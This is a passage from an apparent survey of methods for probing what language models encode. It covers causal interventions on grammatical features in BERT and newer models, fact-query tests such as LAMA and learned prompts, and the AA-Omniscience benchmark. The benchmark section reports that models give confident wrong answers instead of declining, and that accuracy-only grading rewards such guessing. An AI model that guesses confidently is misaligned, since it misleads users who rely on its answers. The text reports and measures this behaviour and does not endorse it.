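With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the original result for fine tags did not replicate. The gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, showed more clearly that all three properties matter to BERT's word predictions, but removing the dependency labels lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points rather than 87. The size of the effect still differs between these two methods, and the published figures come from a single run.

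Even a method that makes small changes can remove more than the intended information. Subjects tend to come early in English sentences, so a probe for subjects may rely partly on word position. Projecting out its direction would then also remove information about position. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave weight to such correlated features even in a setup designed to favour the intended ones. Removing random directions is a poor control for this error because it is unlikely to remove the correlated feature.

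Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control, in which they gave the correct labels back to the model, retrained the output step and checked whether accuracy recovered. For visible words, it returned to above 92% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%, so removing those labels had also removed other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, who used mean projection and LEACE for the removal, got accuracy back to about 97% for all three properties. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used a more direct check on a translation model. After LEACE had removed syntactic features, a classifier could still translate single content words from English to Japanese, which needs no syntax, almost as well as before.

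A linear method can also remove too little. Iterative projection stops when linear probes fail, so it leaves behind any non-linear encoding of the property, which a later layer could still use. BERT seems able to recover some of the erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse tags of visible words from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual level. So if erasing a property from an early layer does no damage, that is not good evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

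### Where BERT uses the number of a noun

Predicting any word in any sentence is a broad test, and many kinds of damage can lower the score. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that depends on the property they wanted to remove. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go", which requires information about the number of "boy". They used iterative projection to erase number from the noun or from the gap, one layer at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

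| Layer | 0–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number erased from the noun | 27–32 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number erased from the gap | 0–4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing random directions caused a drop of at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point at higher layers, so the damage comes from the loss of information about grammatical number.

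At the noun's position, a linear probe can read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but from layer 9 onward BERT no longer needs the number there to choose the verb. The probe's scores would not reveal this change. BERT may still use the number for something else, such as predicting the noun itself, which its training sometimes requires. At the gap where the verb belongs, probes can read the number from the middle layers, but erasing it impairs verb choice only from layer 9 onward.

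At layer 8, erasing number from either the noun or the gap barely lowers accuracy, which suggests that other words in the sentence also carry it. Lasri and colleagues tested this by blocking attention. When they prevented the gap from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they prevented all words from attending to the noun in layers 2 to 8, it fell by up to about 40. Most of the information therefore reaches the gap through other words.

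BERT also stores number differently in nouns and verbs. Lasri and colleagues found that removing directions learned from nouns had little effect at the gap, and removing directions learned from verbs had little effect at the noun. A probe trained on a mixture of nouns and verbs classified both perfectly, but removing its directions hurt BERT at the noun and had little effect at the gap. A probe can therefore score perfectly by reading number in a way that the model does not rely on.

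### Changing a property instead of erasing it

Every English noun is either singular or plural, so no real sentence produces a vector that lacks number. Some of the damage after erasing number may simply come from giving the model a vector unlike any it has processed. Replacing singular with plural avoids part of this problem, since the edited vector should resemble the one for "boys" instead of "boy".

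Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT's verb agreement. They trained separate probes to check each edit. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the intended property, here the number of the subject. Selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, measures how little it changed another one, the number of a noun that stands between subject and verb. Reliability combines the two scores:

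$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

At the last layer, iterative projection had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. Its low completeness is hard to interpret, because the probes used to check it had never seen vectors with grammatical number removed, and their predictions may have been arbitrary. AlterRep uses the same probes as iterative projection but moves each vector across their dividing lines instead of onto them. It had a completeness of 1.00, a selectivity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83, and it made BERT choose the wrong verb form in nearly every sentence. In layers 1 to 9, non-linear edits were more reliable than AlterRep, and no method was reliable at every layer.

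*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlterRep to study a more structural property, whether a word is inside a relative clause. In "The boy that the dogs chase runs", "chase" is inside the clause and agrees with "dogs", while "runs" is outside and agrees with "boy". The experiments showed that BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, and that the effect carries over to a considerable extent between types of relative clause.

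Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited whole parse trees with the structural probe. Normally, training adjusts the probe until its distances match the tree. Tucker and colleagues kept the trained probe fixed and adjusted the word vectors $z$ instead, in small steps that reduced the probe's error $L$ for a tree $t$ of their choice:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\, \nabla_z L\big(\mathrm{probe}(z),\, t\big).$$

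They put the edited vectors back into BERT-large and ran the remaining layers. Each test sentence could be parsed in two ways. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the gap can take "were" if the woman saw both falling, or "was" if "the dog was falling" is a separate clause. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the gap can take a noun or pronoun such as "she", or an adverb such as "immediately".

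Moving the vectors towards one tree made BERT assign higher probability to the words that fit it. With a three-layer distance probe, edits at any layer from 4 to 21 raised the probability of plural verbs more when they used the tree for "were" than when they used the tree for "was". The direction of the change is good evidence that BERT uses something close to tree distance. Such edits can push vectors outside their normal range, much as tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, but disruption alone would not favour the plural for one tree and the singular for the other.

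The depth probe also scored well, but edits based on it had no consistent effect. Edits based on the probes with several layers had larger effects than those based on the linear probe, even though control tasks tend to favour simple probes. Tucker and colleagues also tested a BERT that had been fine-tuned to answer questions, using sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and asking who had the telescope. The probes recovered parse trees well from this model too, but editing the trees hardly changed its answers. The model may have stopped using the syntax that its vectors still contained, though a failed edit can't prove that.

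### Interventions on newer models

Only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used interventions, and all the detailed results above come from BERT or older networks. Acevedo and colleagues removed syntax from DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, but they measured the effect on the similarity of vectors rather than on the model's predictions, so their study does not test whether the model uses syntax.

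Work on left-to-right models has concentrated on verb agreement. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) steered grammatical number in six models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-32B, as they generated text. The method intervened only where "is", "are", "was" or "were" was a likely next word, and made the models use the wrong form with little disruption elsewhere. Graichen and colleagues report a similar result across languages for Gemma 2B. Moving the vectors of Spanish sentences in the direction of English ones reversed the predicted number of the verb.

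Other studies edit the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few recurring components. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) changes single grammatical features in Llama-3-8B, using pairs such as "The parents near the cars" and "The parent near the cars". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a feature in the small model Pythia-70m that marks plural nouns for living things and is partly responsible for plural agreement. Removing this feature from the subject weakens the effect on the verb, and adding it to other subjects produces the effect.

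The same tool can separate what a probe reads from what a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The features that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that both relied on changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. Although this probe tested for truth rather than grammar, the result agrees with Lasri and colleagues' finding for grammatical number in BERT.

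Interventions have also been used to study constructions other than agreement. In "I know what the chef cooked", "what" stands for the missing object of "cooked", so the sentence can end there, whereas in "I know that the chef cooked", the reader expects an object. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) studied such sentences in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Its method, distributed alignment search, looks for a direction along which swapping values between two sentences also swaps the model's predictions. Because the search is trained to change the output, success on its training sentences is weak evidence, and transfer to other constructions is more convincing. The models do share structure between constructions, but *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the effects were stronger when both sentences were about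 living things or both were not, so the grammatical information is partly tied to meaning, as with the plural feature in Pythia-70m.

All these edits switch a property from one value to another, but some grammatical preferences are a matter of degree. For example, some verbs are more often followed by "Mary a book" and others by "a book to Mary". *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) found a direction for this kind of preference in vectors from large language models. Moving the vectors along it by different amounts systematically shifted which structure the models preferred.

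## Measuring stored facts through a model's answers

Probes and interventions work on the vectors inside a network, whereas a fact query tests only which word the model uses to fill a gap. The result is hard to interpret because the model may guess correctly without having stored the fact, or may get a stored fact wrong because the prompt is badly worded.

### One template and one missing word

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA ("language model analysis"), the test that most later studies build on, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* Its largest part, T-REx, contains about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, such as place of birth, manufacturer and capital. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples. Smaller parts contain facts about births and deaths, common-sense statements such as "Ravens can ___", and 305 reading-comprehension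 questions rewritten as sentences with a gap.

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation. For every fact, the model ranks about 21,000 candidate words to fill the gap in the template, and the fact counts as known if the correct object ranks first. The score for a relation is the percentage of its facts that count as known, and the overall score is the average over relations.

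Every answer in LAMA must be a single token, such as "Florence", which excludes places whose names BERT splits into several tokens. Petroni and colleagues set this limit because generating several tokens requires extra choices that would affect the score, such as how to compare long answers with short ones.

One of the queries is "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", and the correct answer is Florence. BERT-large ranked these five words highest:

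| Word | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | −1.8 | 17% |
| Florence | −1.8 | 17% |
| Naples | −1.9 | 15% |
| Milan | −2.4 | 9% |
| Bologna | −2.5 | 8% |

BERT scores Rome above Florence, the correct answer, by too little to show in the rounded scores, but it gets no credit, just as if it had ranked Florence last. All five words are Italian cities, which may reflect something BERT learned about Conti or only that his name sounds Italian.

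On T-REx, BERT-base scored 31.1%, BERT-large 32.3% and ELMo 4.7%. Petroni and colleagues compared these models with a conventional program that extracts facts from text. They gave the program the Wikipedia sentences that state the test facts, along with help in matching names, and it scored 33.8%. BERT-large scored nearly as high without any text to consult, and it ranked the correct object among its top ten words for about 60% of the facts.

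Accuracy varied widely between relations. BERT-large scored 74.5% on "capital" and "capital of", the two relations in which each subject has one object and each object has one subject. It scored 16.1% on a separate set of birthplaces and 1.4% on dates of birth.

### Better prompts and the lower-bound argument

Some of BERT's errors on LAMA come from faults in the test. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", the answer marked correct is "dog", and BERT-large's top prediction was "dogs". For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, the expected answer is "Labor", and BERT-large's top prediction was "Labour". Petroni and colleagues also found that other templates worked better than theirs for some relations. They therefore described their scores as a lower bound on the facts stored in the models.

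Jiang and colleagues tried to raise this bound by finding better prompts automatically. In one method, they searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and object of a known fact. The words between them often express the relation, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields the prompt "x was born in y". If the words that express the relation are elsewhere, as in "The capital of France is Paris", the shortest path between the two names in the dependency tree yields "capital of x is y".

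They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back, which can turn "x shares a border with y" into "x adjoins y". They released the resulting collection as LPAQA.

Different prompts can work for different facts, so Jiang and colleagues also combined them. If a relation has prompts $t_1, \dots, t_T$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to one, the score of a candidate answer $y$ for subject $x$ is

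$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i).$$

They learned the weights from a separate set of facts, about 950 per relation, none of which appears in the test.

For example, BERT completed the handwritten prompt "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel" (log-probability −1.06) and ranked the correct answer, "Microsoft", second (−2.21). With "___ released the DirectX", a prompt mined from Wikipedia, BERT ranked "Microsoft" first (−1.77). "Intel" was not among the top five, so its log-probability was at most −3.19, the value for the fifth word.

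With equal weights, Microsoft scores $(-2.21 - 1.77)/2 = -1.99$ and Intel at most $(-1.06 - 3.19)/2 \approx -2.13$, so the combination gives the correct answer, Microsoft. Averaging logarithms penalises any answer that one of the prompts makes very unlikely.

The table shows the best results on T-REx. In the last row, a fact counts as known if any of the prompts for its relation produces the right answer.

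| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single prompt per relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Any prompt succeeds | 52.6 | 56.1 |

Changing one word in a prompt can noticeably affect BERT's accuracy. Replacing "x plays in y position" with "x plays at y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points, and replacing "created" with "made" in "x was created in y" raised it by 10.8. BERT's failure on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it has not stored the fact.

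The lower-bound argument assumes, however, that correct answers come from stored facts. This is especially doubtful for the last row of the table, where the model gets around 40 attempts at each fact. For the relation that places something on a continent, seven prompts that each always produced a different continent would together get every fact right, even if the model had stored nothing about any of the places. The weighted combination gives only one answer per fact, so its 39.6% is a safer estimate than 52.6%, but it can also benefit from guessing.

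### Correct answers without the fact

A program that always gives the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0% on T-REx, compared with 31.1% for BERT-base. It scores this high because some relations have one answer that is much more common than the others. For example, more than half of the answers for native language are "French".

To correct for this, Jiang and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each answer and averaged the results, so that "French" and "Malayalam" count equally. On this measure, always giving the most common answer scores only 2.2%, while BERT-base with the handwritten prompts scores 22.8%. BERT must therefore be doing more than repeating common answers, though it could still be guessing in other ways.

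Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, showed that BERT often guesses from people's names. When asked for the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, BERT-base answers "French". But it answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and "Albanian", "Spanish" and "English" for three other French-speaking actors. This strategy does well on LAMA because most people with Italian-sounding names do speak Italian.

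Poerner and colleagues built a harder version of the test, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), with two filters. The first removes every fact whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It removes 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The second filter applies to facts about people. For the query about Jean Marais, it prompts BERT for the language in which "Jean" is a common name, then does the same for "Marais". If "French" is among the top three answers for either name, the filter removes the fact.

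On the T-REx facts and the birth and death facts combined, BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. The filtered questions are hard mainly for a model that has to work from the subject's name. Poerner and colleagues replaced the name in the prompt with a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links, which identifies the person or thing without spelling out the name. With these vectors, BERT-base scored 29.1% on the original test and 28.2% on the filtered one, so the remaining questions are unlikely to be harder in general.

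The drop of nine points is still only a rough measure of guessing. BERT may have stored the fact that Jean Marais spoke French and also associate "Jean" with French, in which case the filter removes a fact that BERT has stored. But with handwritten prompts, BERT-base scores only 21.8% on the filtered T-REx, less than the 23.8% from always giving the most common answer.

The prompt can bias an answer even when the subject is left out. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second set of facts for the same 41 relations, called WIKI-UNI, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover on average 48% of its facts in LAMA, but only 8% in WIKI-UNI. A model that retrieves facts should therefore give much more varied answers on WIKI-UNI.

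BERT-large's predictions were almost as concentrated on WIKI-UNI as on LAMA. Its five most frequent predictions covered 58% of the facts on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, while its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

Cao and colleagues then hid the subject too, so that the prompt became "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the answers to these prompts correlated above 0.6 with the answers to the full prompts on WIKI-UNI. They conclude that BERT mostly makes guided guesses, in which the prompt determines the likely answers and the subject only shifts them somewhat.

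They also offer a less flattering explanation for why better prompts succeed. For the relation between a person and the place where they worked, the handwritten prompt "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% on LAMA. The prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, although it expresses a different relation. It scored higher because the cities BERT predicts after "was born in" happen to match the most common answers in the test. In general, the closer the answers to a prompt with no subject filled in were to the distribution of correct answers in LAMA, the higher the prompt scored.

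This explanation does not cover every improvement. The handwritten prompt for nationality, "x is y citizen", scored 0% because the expected answer is a country name, while the sentence needs an adjective such as "Norwegian". The prompt "x returned to y" scored 43.6%. It fits the distribution of answers better, but it also allows a country name in the gap, so some of the gain probably comes from fixing the grammatical mismatch.

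The result on WIKI-UNI is also consistent with the model storing some facts. The most common answer to a relation covers only 1.7% of its facts there, so guessing that answer every time would score far below 16.5%. Some of the drop may come from WIKI-UNI containing more obscure answers, since it makes all answers equally frequent. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT does better on objects that its training text mentions often.

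The best evidence that BERT stores facts comes from the two capital-city relations. In these relations, each answer is correct for only one subject, so always giving the most common answer scores 1.8%. BERT-base scored 68.0% with a plain handwritten prompt.

Extra text in the prompt does not make the results easier to interpret. Cao and colleagues gave BERT a solved example, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before asking where Steve Jobs was born. This helped BERT produce the right type of answer, such as a place instead of a year, but did not help it choose the right place. Adding a relevant passage, such as "Jobs lives in California", helped mainly when the passage contained the answer or allowed BERT to reconstruct it.

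### The same fact in different words

A person who knows when a series premiered can answer however the question is worded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, used this idea to test whether BERT's answers depend on the fact or on the wording. Their ParaRel collection has 328 prompts for 38 relations. Linguistically trained annotators checked that prompts for the same relation mean the same thing, as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" do.

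*Consistency* is the percentage of pairs of prompts that produce the same answer for the same subject, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose four prompts about *Homeland* produce "Showtime", "Showtime", "Showtime" and "NBC". Four prompts form six pairs. The three pairs without "NBC" agree, so consistency is 50%, although three of the four answers are correct.

Elazar and colleagues measured consistency on 31 relations that allow only one correct answer per subject. With other relations, such as a country's neighbours, two different answers can both be right. The study also restricted the model to the possible answers for each relation, which makes the task easier than LAMA and explains why the accuracies here are higher.

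| Measure | BERT-large | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with LAMA's prompt | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| Consistency | 61.1 | 100.0 |
| Correct with every prompt | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Correct with at least one prompt | 65.7 | 23.2 |

BERT-large thus knows either 30% or 66% of these facts, depending on how strict the criterion is. The criterion behind the lower figure is too strict, since a single odd prompt can disqualify a fact. The one behind the higher figure gives the model about nine attempts at each fact, so it has the same problem as Jiang and colleagues' most generous score.

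BERT-large missed about a third of the facts with every prompt, which Elazar and colleagues take as evidence that it has not stored much of T-REx. Nine failures are better evidence that a fact is missing than one, but they are not conclusive, because another prompt could still succeed.

Consistency doesn't prove knowledge either. Always giving the most common answer is perfectly consistent, and it gets 23.1% of the facts right with every prompt (last column). As expected, BERT-large was more consistent on facts that it got right at least once (65%) than on facts that it never got right (48%). But even on the latter, it gave the same wrong answer to both prompts in nearly half of the pairs.

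### Prompts trained on other facts

Jiang and colleagues used training facts to mine, choose and weight their prompts, but they took the wording from Wikipedia sentences and paraphrases, so most of the prompts read like English. Later methods search for whatever wording makes the model answer the training facts correctly. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) puts five or seven adjustable tokens between the subject and the gap. It replaces them one at a time, using the model's gradients to find the token that most increases the probability of the correct answers in a training set of up to 1,000 facts per relation.

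The prompts are rarely grammatical. For the position an athlete plays, the search produced "x ediatric striker ice baseman defensive y". The search raised BERT-base's score on T-REx to 43.3%, which Shin and colleagues took as evidence that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

They also tested whether BERT uses stored associations when the answer is in the prompt. They gave it sentences such as "Ryo Kase (born November 9, 1974 in Yokohama) is a Japanese actor" and asked for a fact stated in each, here the birthplace. BERT was right 90.7% of the time. When they replaced the answers with random ones, for example "Yorkshire" for "Yokohama", its accuracy fell to 56.4%. A program trained to extract facts from sentences scored about 58% on both versions.

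BERT had evidently relied on more than the sentence. It may have recalled Ryo Kase's birthplace, but an association between Japanese names and Japanese cities would produce a similar drop.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, removed the requirement that a prompt consist of real tokens. Their method, OptiPrompt, places vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ in the prompt and adjusts their numbers directly, while every parameter of BERT stays fixed. If a relation has $n$ training facts with subjects $s_k$ and objects $o_k$, the method looks for the vectors that give the correct objects the highest average log-probability:

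$$\max_{v_1, \dots, v_m} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(o_k \mid s_k, v_1, \dots, v_m).$$

The score on T-REx rose to 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt's prompts in the same setup.

The 48.6% score may overstate how many of the facts BERT stores. Zhong and colleagues showed that the training facts help with the test facts, even though the two sets don't overlap, because the answers follow patterns. They trained a simple classifier that uses only the words in the subject's name, with no access to a language model, and it got 24.6% of the test facts right.

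The classifier did much better on two relations. It scored 59.6% on membership of organisations, apparently by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA, and 62.0% on manufacturers, using rules such as "a Chevrolet Impala comes from Chevrolet".

A trained prompt can learn such patterns too. Shin and colleagues tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and the training answers from their prompts, but they acknowledged that the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely. Zhong and colleagues found that AutoPrompt's prompt for the office a person held, which contains the words "explorers", "voting", "municipal" and "consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

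To measure how much a prompt can learn by itself, Zhong and colleagues trained prompts for networks that cannot supply any facts, much as control tasks test what a linguistic probe learns from its labels. One network was a BERT with all its parameters set at random, and in the other, only the word vectors were random. OptiPrompt got some test facts right with both networks, mostly by producing the most common answer. AutoPrompt got some right only with the second, probably because its search works poorly on a fully random network.

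They then divided T-REx into easy and hard facts. A fact is *easy* if the name classifier gets it right, or if either randomised network does after full fine-tuning on the training facts. These 10,546 facts can be predicted without anything BERT learned about them from text. The other 23,493 are *hard*. The table shows BERT-base's accuracy, with the two capital-city relations in the last column.

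| Prompt | All facts | Easy | Hard | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 | 68.0 |
| LPAQA, best single prompt | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 | 65.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 | 59.6 |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the handwritten prompts on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement is on facts that a model can predict from patterns in the training data. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones, so it is better than AutoPrompt at learning these patterns and probably also at bringing out what BERT has stored.

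The results for capitals support this reading. Other countries' capitals don't help predict the capital of France, so there is no pattern to learn in training, and the handwritten prompts did better than every trained one.

The division into easy and hard facts does not cleanly separate guessed facts from stored ones. BERT gets 41.5% of the easy facts right with handwritten prompts, which use no training data, so it may have stored many of the facts that are also predictable. Zhong and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated classifier might predict some of the hard facts, and they found signs of learned guesses among them. When asked for the continent of Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, BERT answered "Antarctica" with both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, because that is by far the most common answer in the data for continents.

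### Question tests of current models

Since these experiments with BERT, models have become able to answer ordinary questions at any length. They can also decline to answer, which LAMA does not allow. A LAMA score counts a lucky guess as knowledge and does not penalize a wrong one. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that such grading gives models and the companies that train them an incentive to attempt every question.

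The firm's own test, *AA-Omniscience*, penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote its 6,000 questions with the help of an AI agent, drawing on authoritative sources in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The models cannot use search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A second model grades the answers, and it would class "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers in these four classes, the three main measures are

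$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It measures how often the model guessed wrong when it could have declined to answer. The index is zero if a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

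When the test appeared in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, and only three of 36 models had an index above zero. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed an accuracy of 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered the index of most models. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 still reached 79%, the highest accuracy so far. The table shows these models at their highest settings, along with some others from 2025. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two figures in the same row.

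| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16 | 26 | about −6 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39 | 81 | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36 | about 49 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | before revision | 67 | about 73 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | revised, late 2026 | 79 | about 57 | 67 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower index, because it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy and the best index. It gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right, but there were so few of these that its wrong answers made up only about 12% of the total.

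Other models had the lowest hallucination rates. On the revised test, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had a rate of 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next at 8%. Before the revision, the lowest rate was 1%, for the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B. A rate of 1% means that when the model did not answer correctly, it nearly always declined to answer or gave a partly correct answer. The rate does not measure how many facts the model has stored.

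### Why guessing and storage are different quantities

Suppose two models have both stored the answers to the same 40 of 100 questions. One guesses on the other 60 and gets six right, while the other declines all 60. The first has an accuracy of 46%, a hallucination rate of 100% and an index of −8. The second has an accuracy of 40%, a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 40. None of the difference between their scores comes from stored facts. A third model that stored the same 40 answers, but declined ten of those questions as well as the other 60, would have an accuracy of 30%.

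The hallucination rate can even rise when a model learns more. A model that gives 30 wrong answers and declines 30 questions has a rate of 50%. If further training teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 30 wrong answers but declines only 10 questions, so its rate rises to 75%.

Changes between real models confirm that the two quantities can move separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate at the highest setting fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by only four points. The newer model may have stored somewhat more facts, but the main change is how often it declines to answer. That is a large improvement for someone who relies on the model's answers, and it rightly raises the model's score on the index.

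The index has its own weakness. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models on the original test. Jackson and colleagues point out that no real model came close to declining every question, as even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of them.

Of the three measures, accuracy comes closest to the amount stored, but it is imperfect for reasons that also applied to LAMA. Each question has only one wording. Jackson and colleagues ran the full test ten times with some of the models and got nearly the same index each time, but repeating a question in the same words does not show how the model would respond to a paraphrase. Many of the models also reason at length before they answer, so they may work out some answers from other stored facts.

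The percentage also depends on which questions the test includes. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on leading models to make sure the test was hard enough, and the 2026 revision removed questions that most models could answer. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all facts in these fields that the model has stored. Its accuracy on a random sample of those facts could be quite different.

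Memorised test questions are a less serious concern. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions, which models could have learned in training, and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the index averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991).

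## How linguistic probes and factual queries differ

The results of linguistic probes and fact queries are easy to confuse because both methods produce a percentage and researchers call both probing. For example, *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites Petroni and colleagues' LAMA as evidence of what probing classifiers can recover, although LAMA trains no classifier. The table lists the main differences.

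| | Linguistic probe | Fact query |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer lies | In the sentence given | In the model's weights |
| What decodes it | A classifier that the researcher trains | The model's own output head |
| What the researcher fits to labelled data | The classifier | Nothing, or the prompt if it is a learned one |
| What the score describes | One layer, or a mixture of layers | The whole model with a particular prompt |
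| Why the score may be too high | The probe learns the task from its labels | The model guesses well |
| Why the score may be too low | The probe is too simple or has too little data | The wording does not suit the model |

### One sentence under both methods

Given the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", an edge probe takes the vectors for "Dante" and "born" and predicts the grammatical relation between them. A reader who has never heard of Dante can see that "Dante" is the subject, and an invented name in its place would get the same label. The language model needs some knowledge of English, stored in its weights, to encode the relation, but it can apply that knowledge to a sentence about anyone, including people its training text never mentioned.

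Completing the query "Dante was born in ___" requires information about Dante in particular. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, divide such a query into two steps, typing and ranking. Typing means working out what kind of answer fits, here a place or a date, which a reader who has never heard of Dante can do. Ranking means choosing Florence over Rome and other places, and only this step requires the fact. A fact query therefore includes a small language task, typing, and a model that has stored the fact can still fail at that task.

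BERT outputs words, so it can complete a factual query directly with a word such as "Florence." It isn't trained to output the label "subject" for a pair of vectors, so for a linguistic probe the researcher has to train a classifier to do this. A probe can therefore detect information that never affects the model's output, while a query detects only information that does.

A probe on layer 7 of BERT-base does not use the five layers above it, so its score describes the vectors at that depth. A factual query runs through all 12 layers and the output head. If the model answers "Florence", any of the layers may have contributed, and the query's score does not show which.

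A linear probe can miss information that the model uses in a non-linear form, so a probe's score is not a reliable upper limit on what the model uses. A query's score is also not a reliable lower limit on what the model stores, because the model can answer correctly by guessing from a name.

### Why the methods need different controls

A probe trained to find the subject of "Dante was born in Florence" should also find the subject of "Keats died in Rome", because the same rule of English applies. Researchers hope to find this kind of generalisation. Their main worry is that the probe memorises its labels, so Hewitt and Liang test it on arbitrary labels.

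Generalisation from one fact to another is a concern when probing for facts. Zhong and colleagues give the example that knowing Dante's birthplace should not help anyone work out John Donne's. If training a prompt on Dante improves the answer for Donne, the training may have made the prompt a better query, or it may have fitted the prompt to a pattern in the answers. Only a better query would help show what the model has stored.

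Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a precise definition of facts that do not follow from one another. In their model of *arbitrary facts*, each question $c$ has a set of possible answers $\mathcal{R}_c$, and the correct answer $a_c$ is a random choice from that set, independent of the answers to all other questions. It follows that

$$P\big(a_c = a \mid \text{the answers to all other questions}\big) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}_c|}.$$

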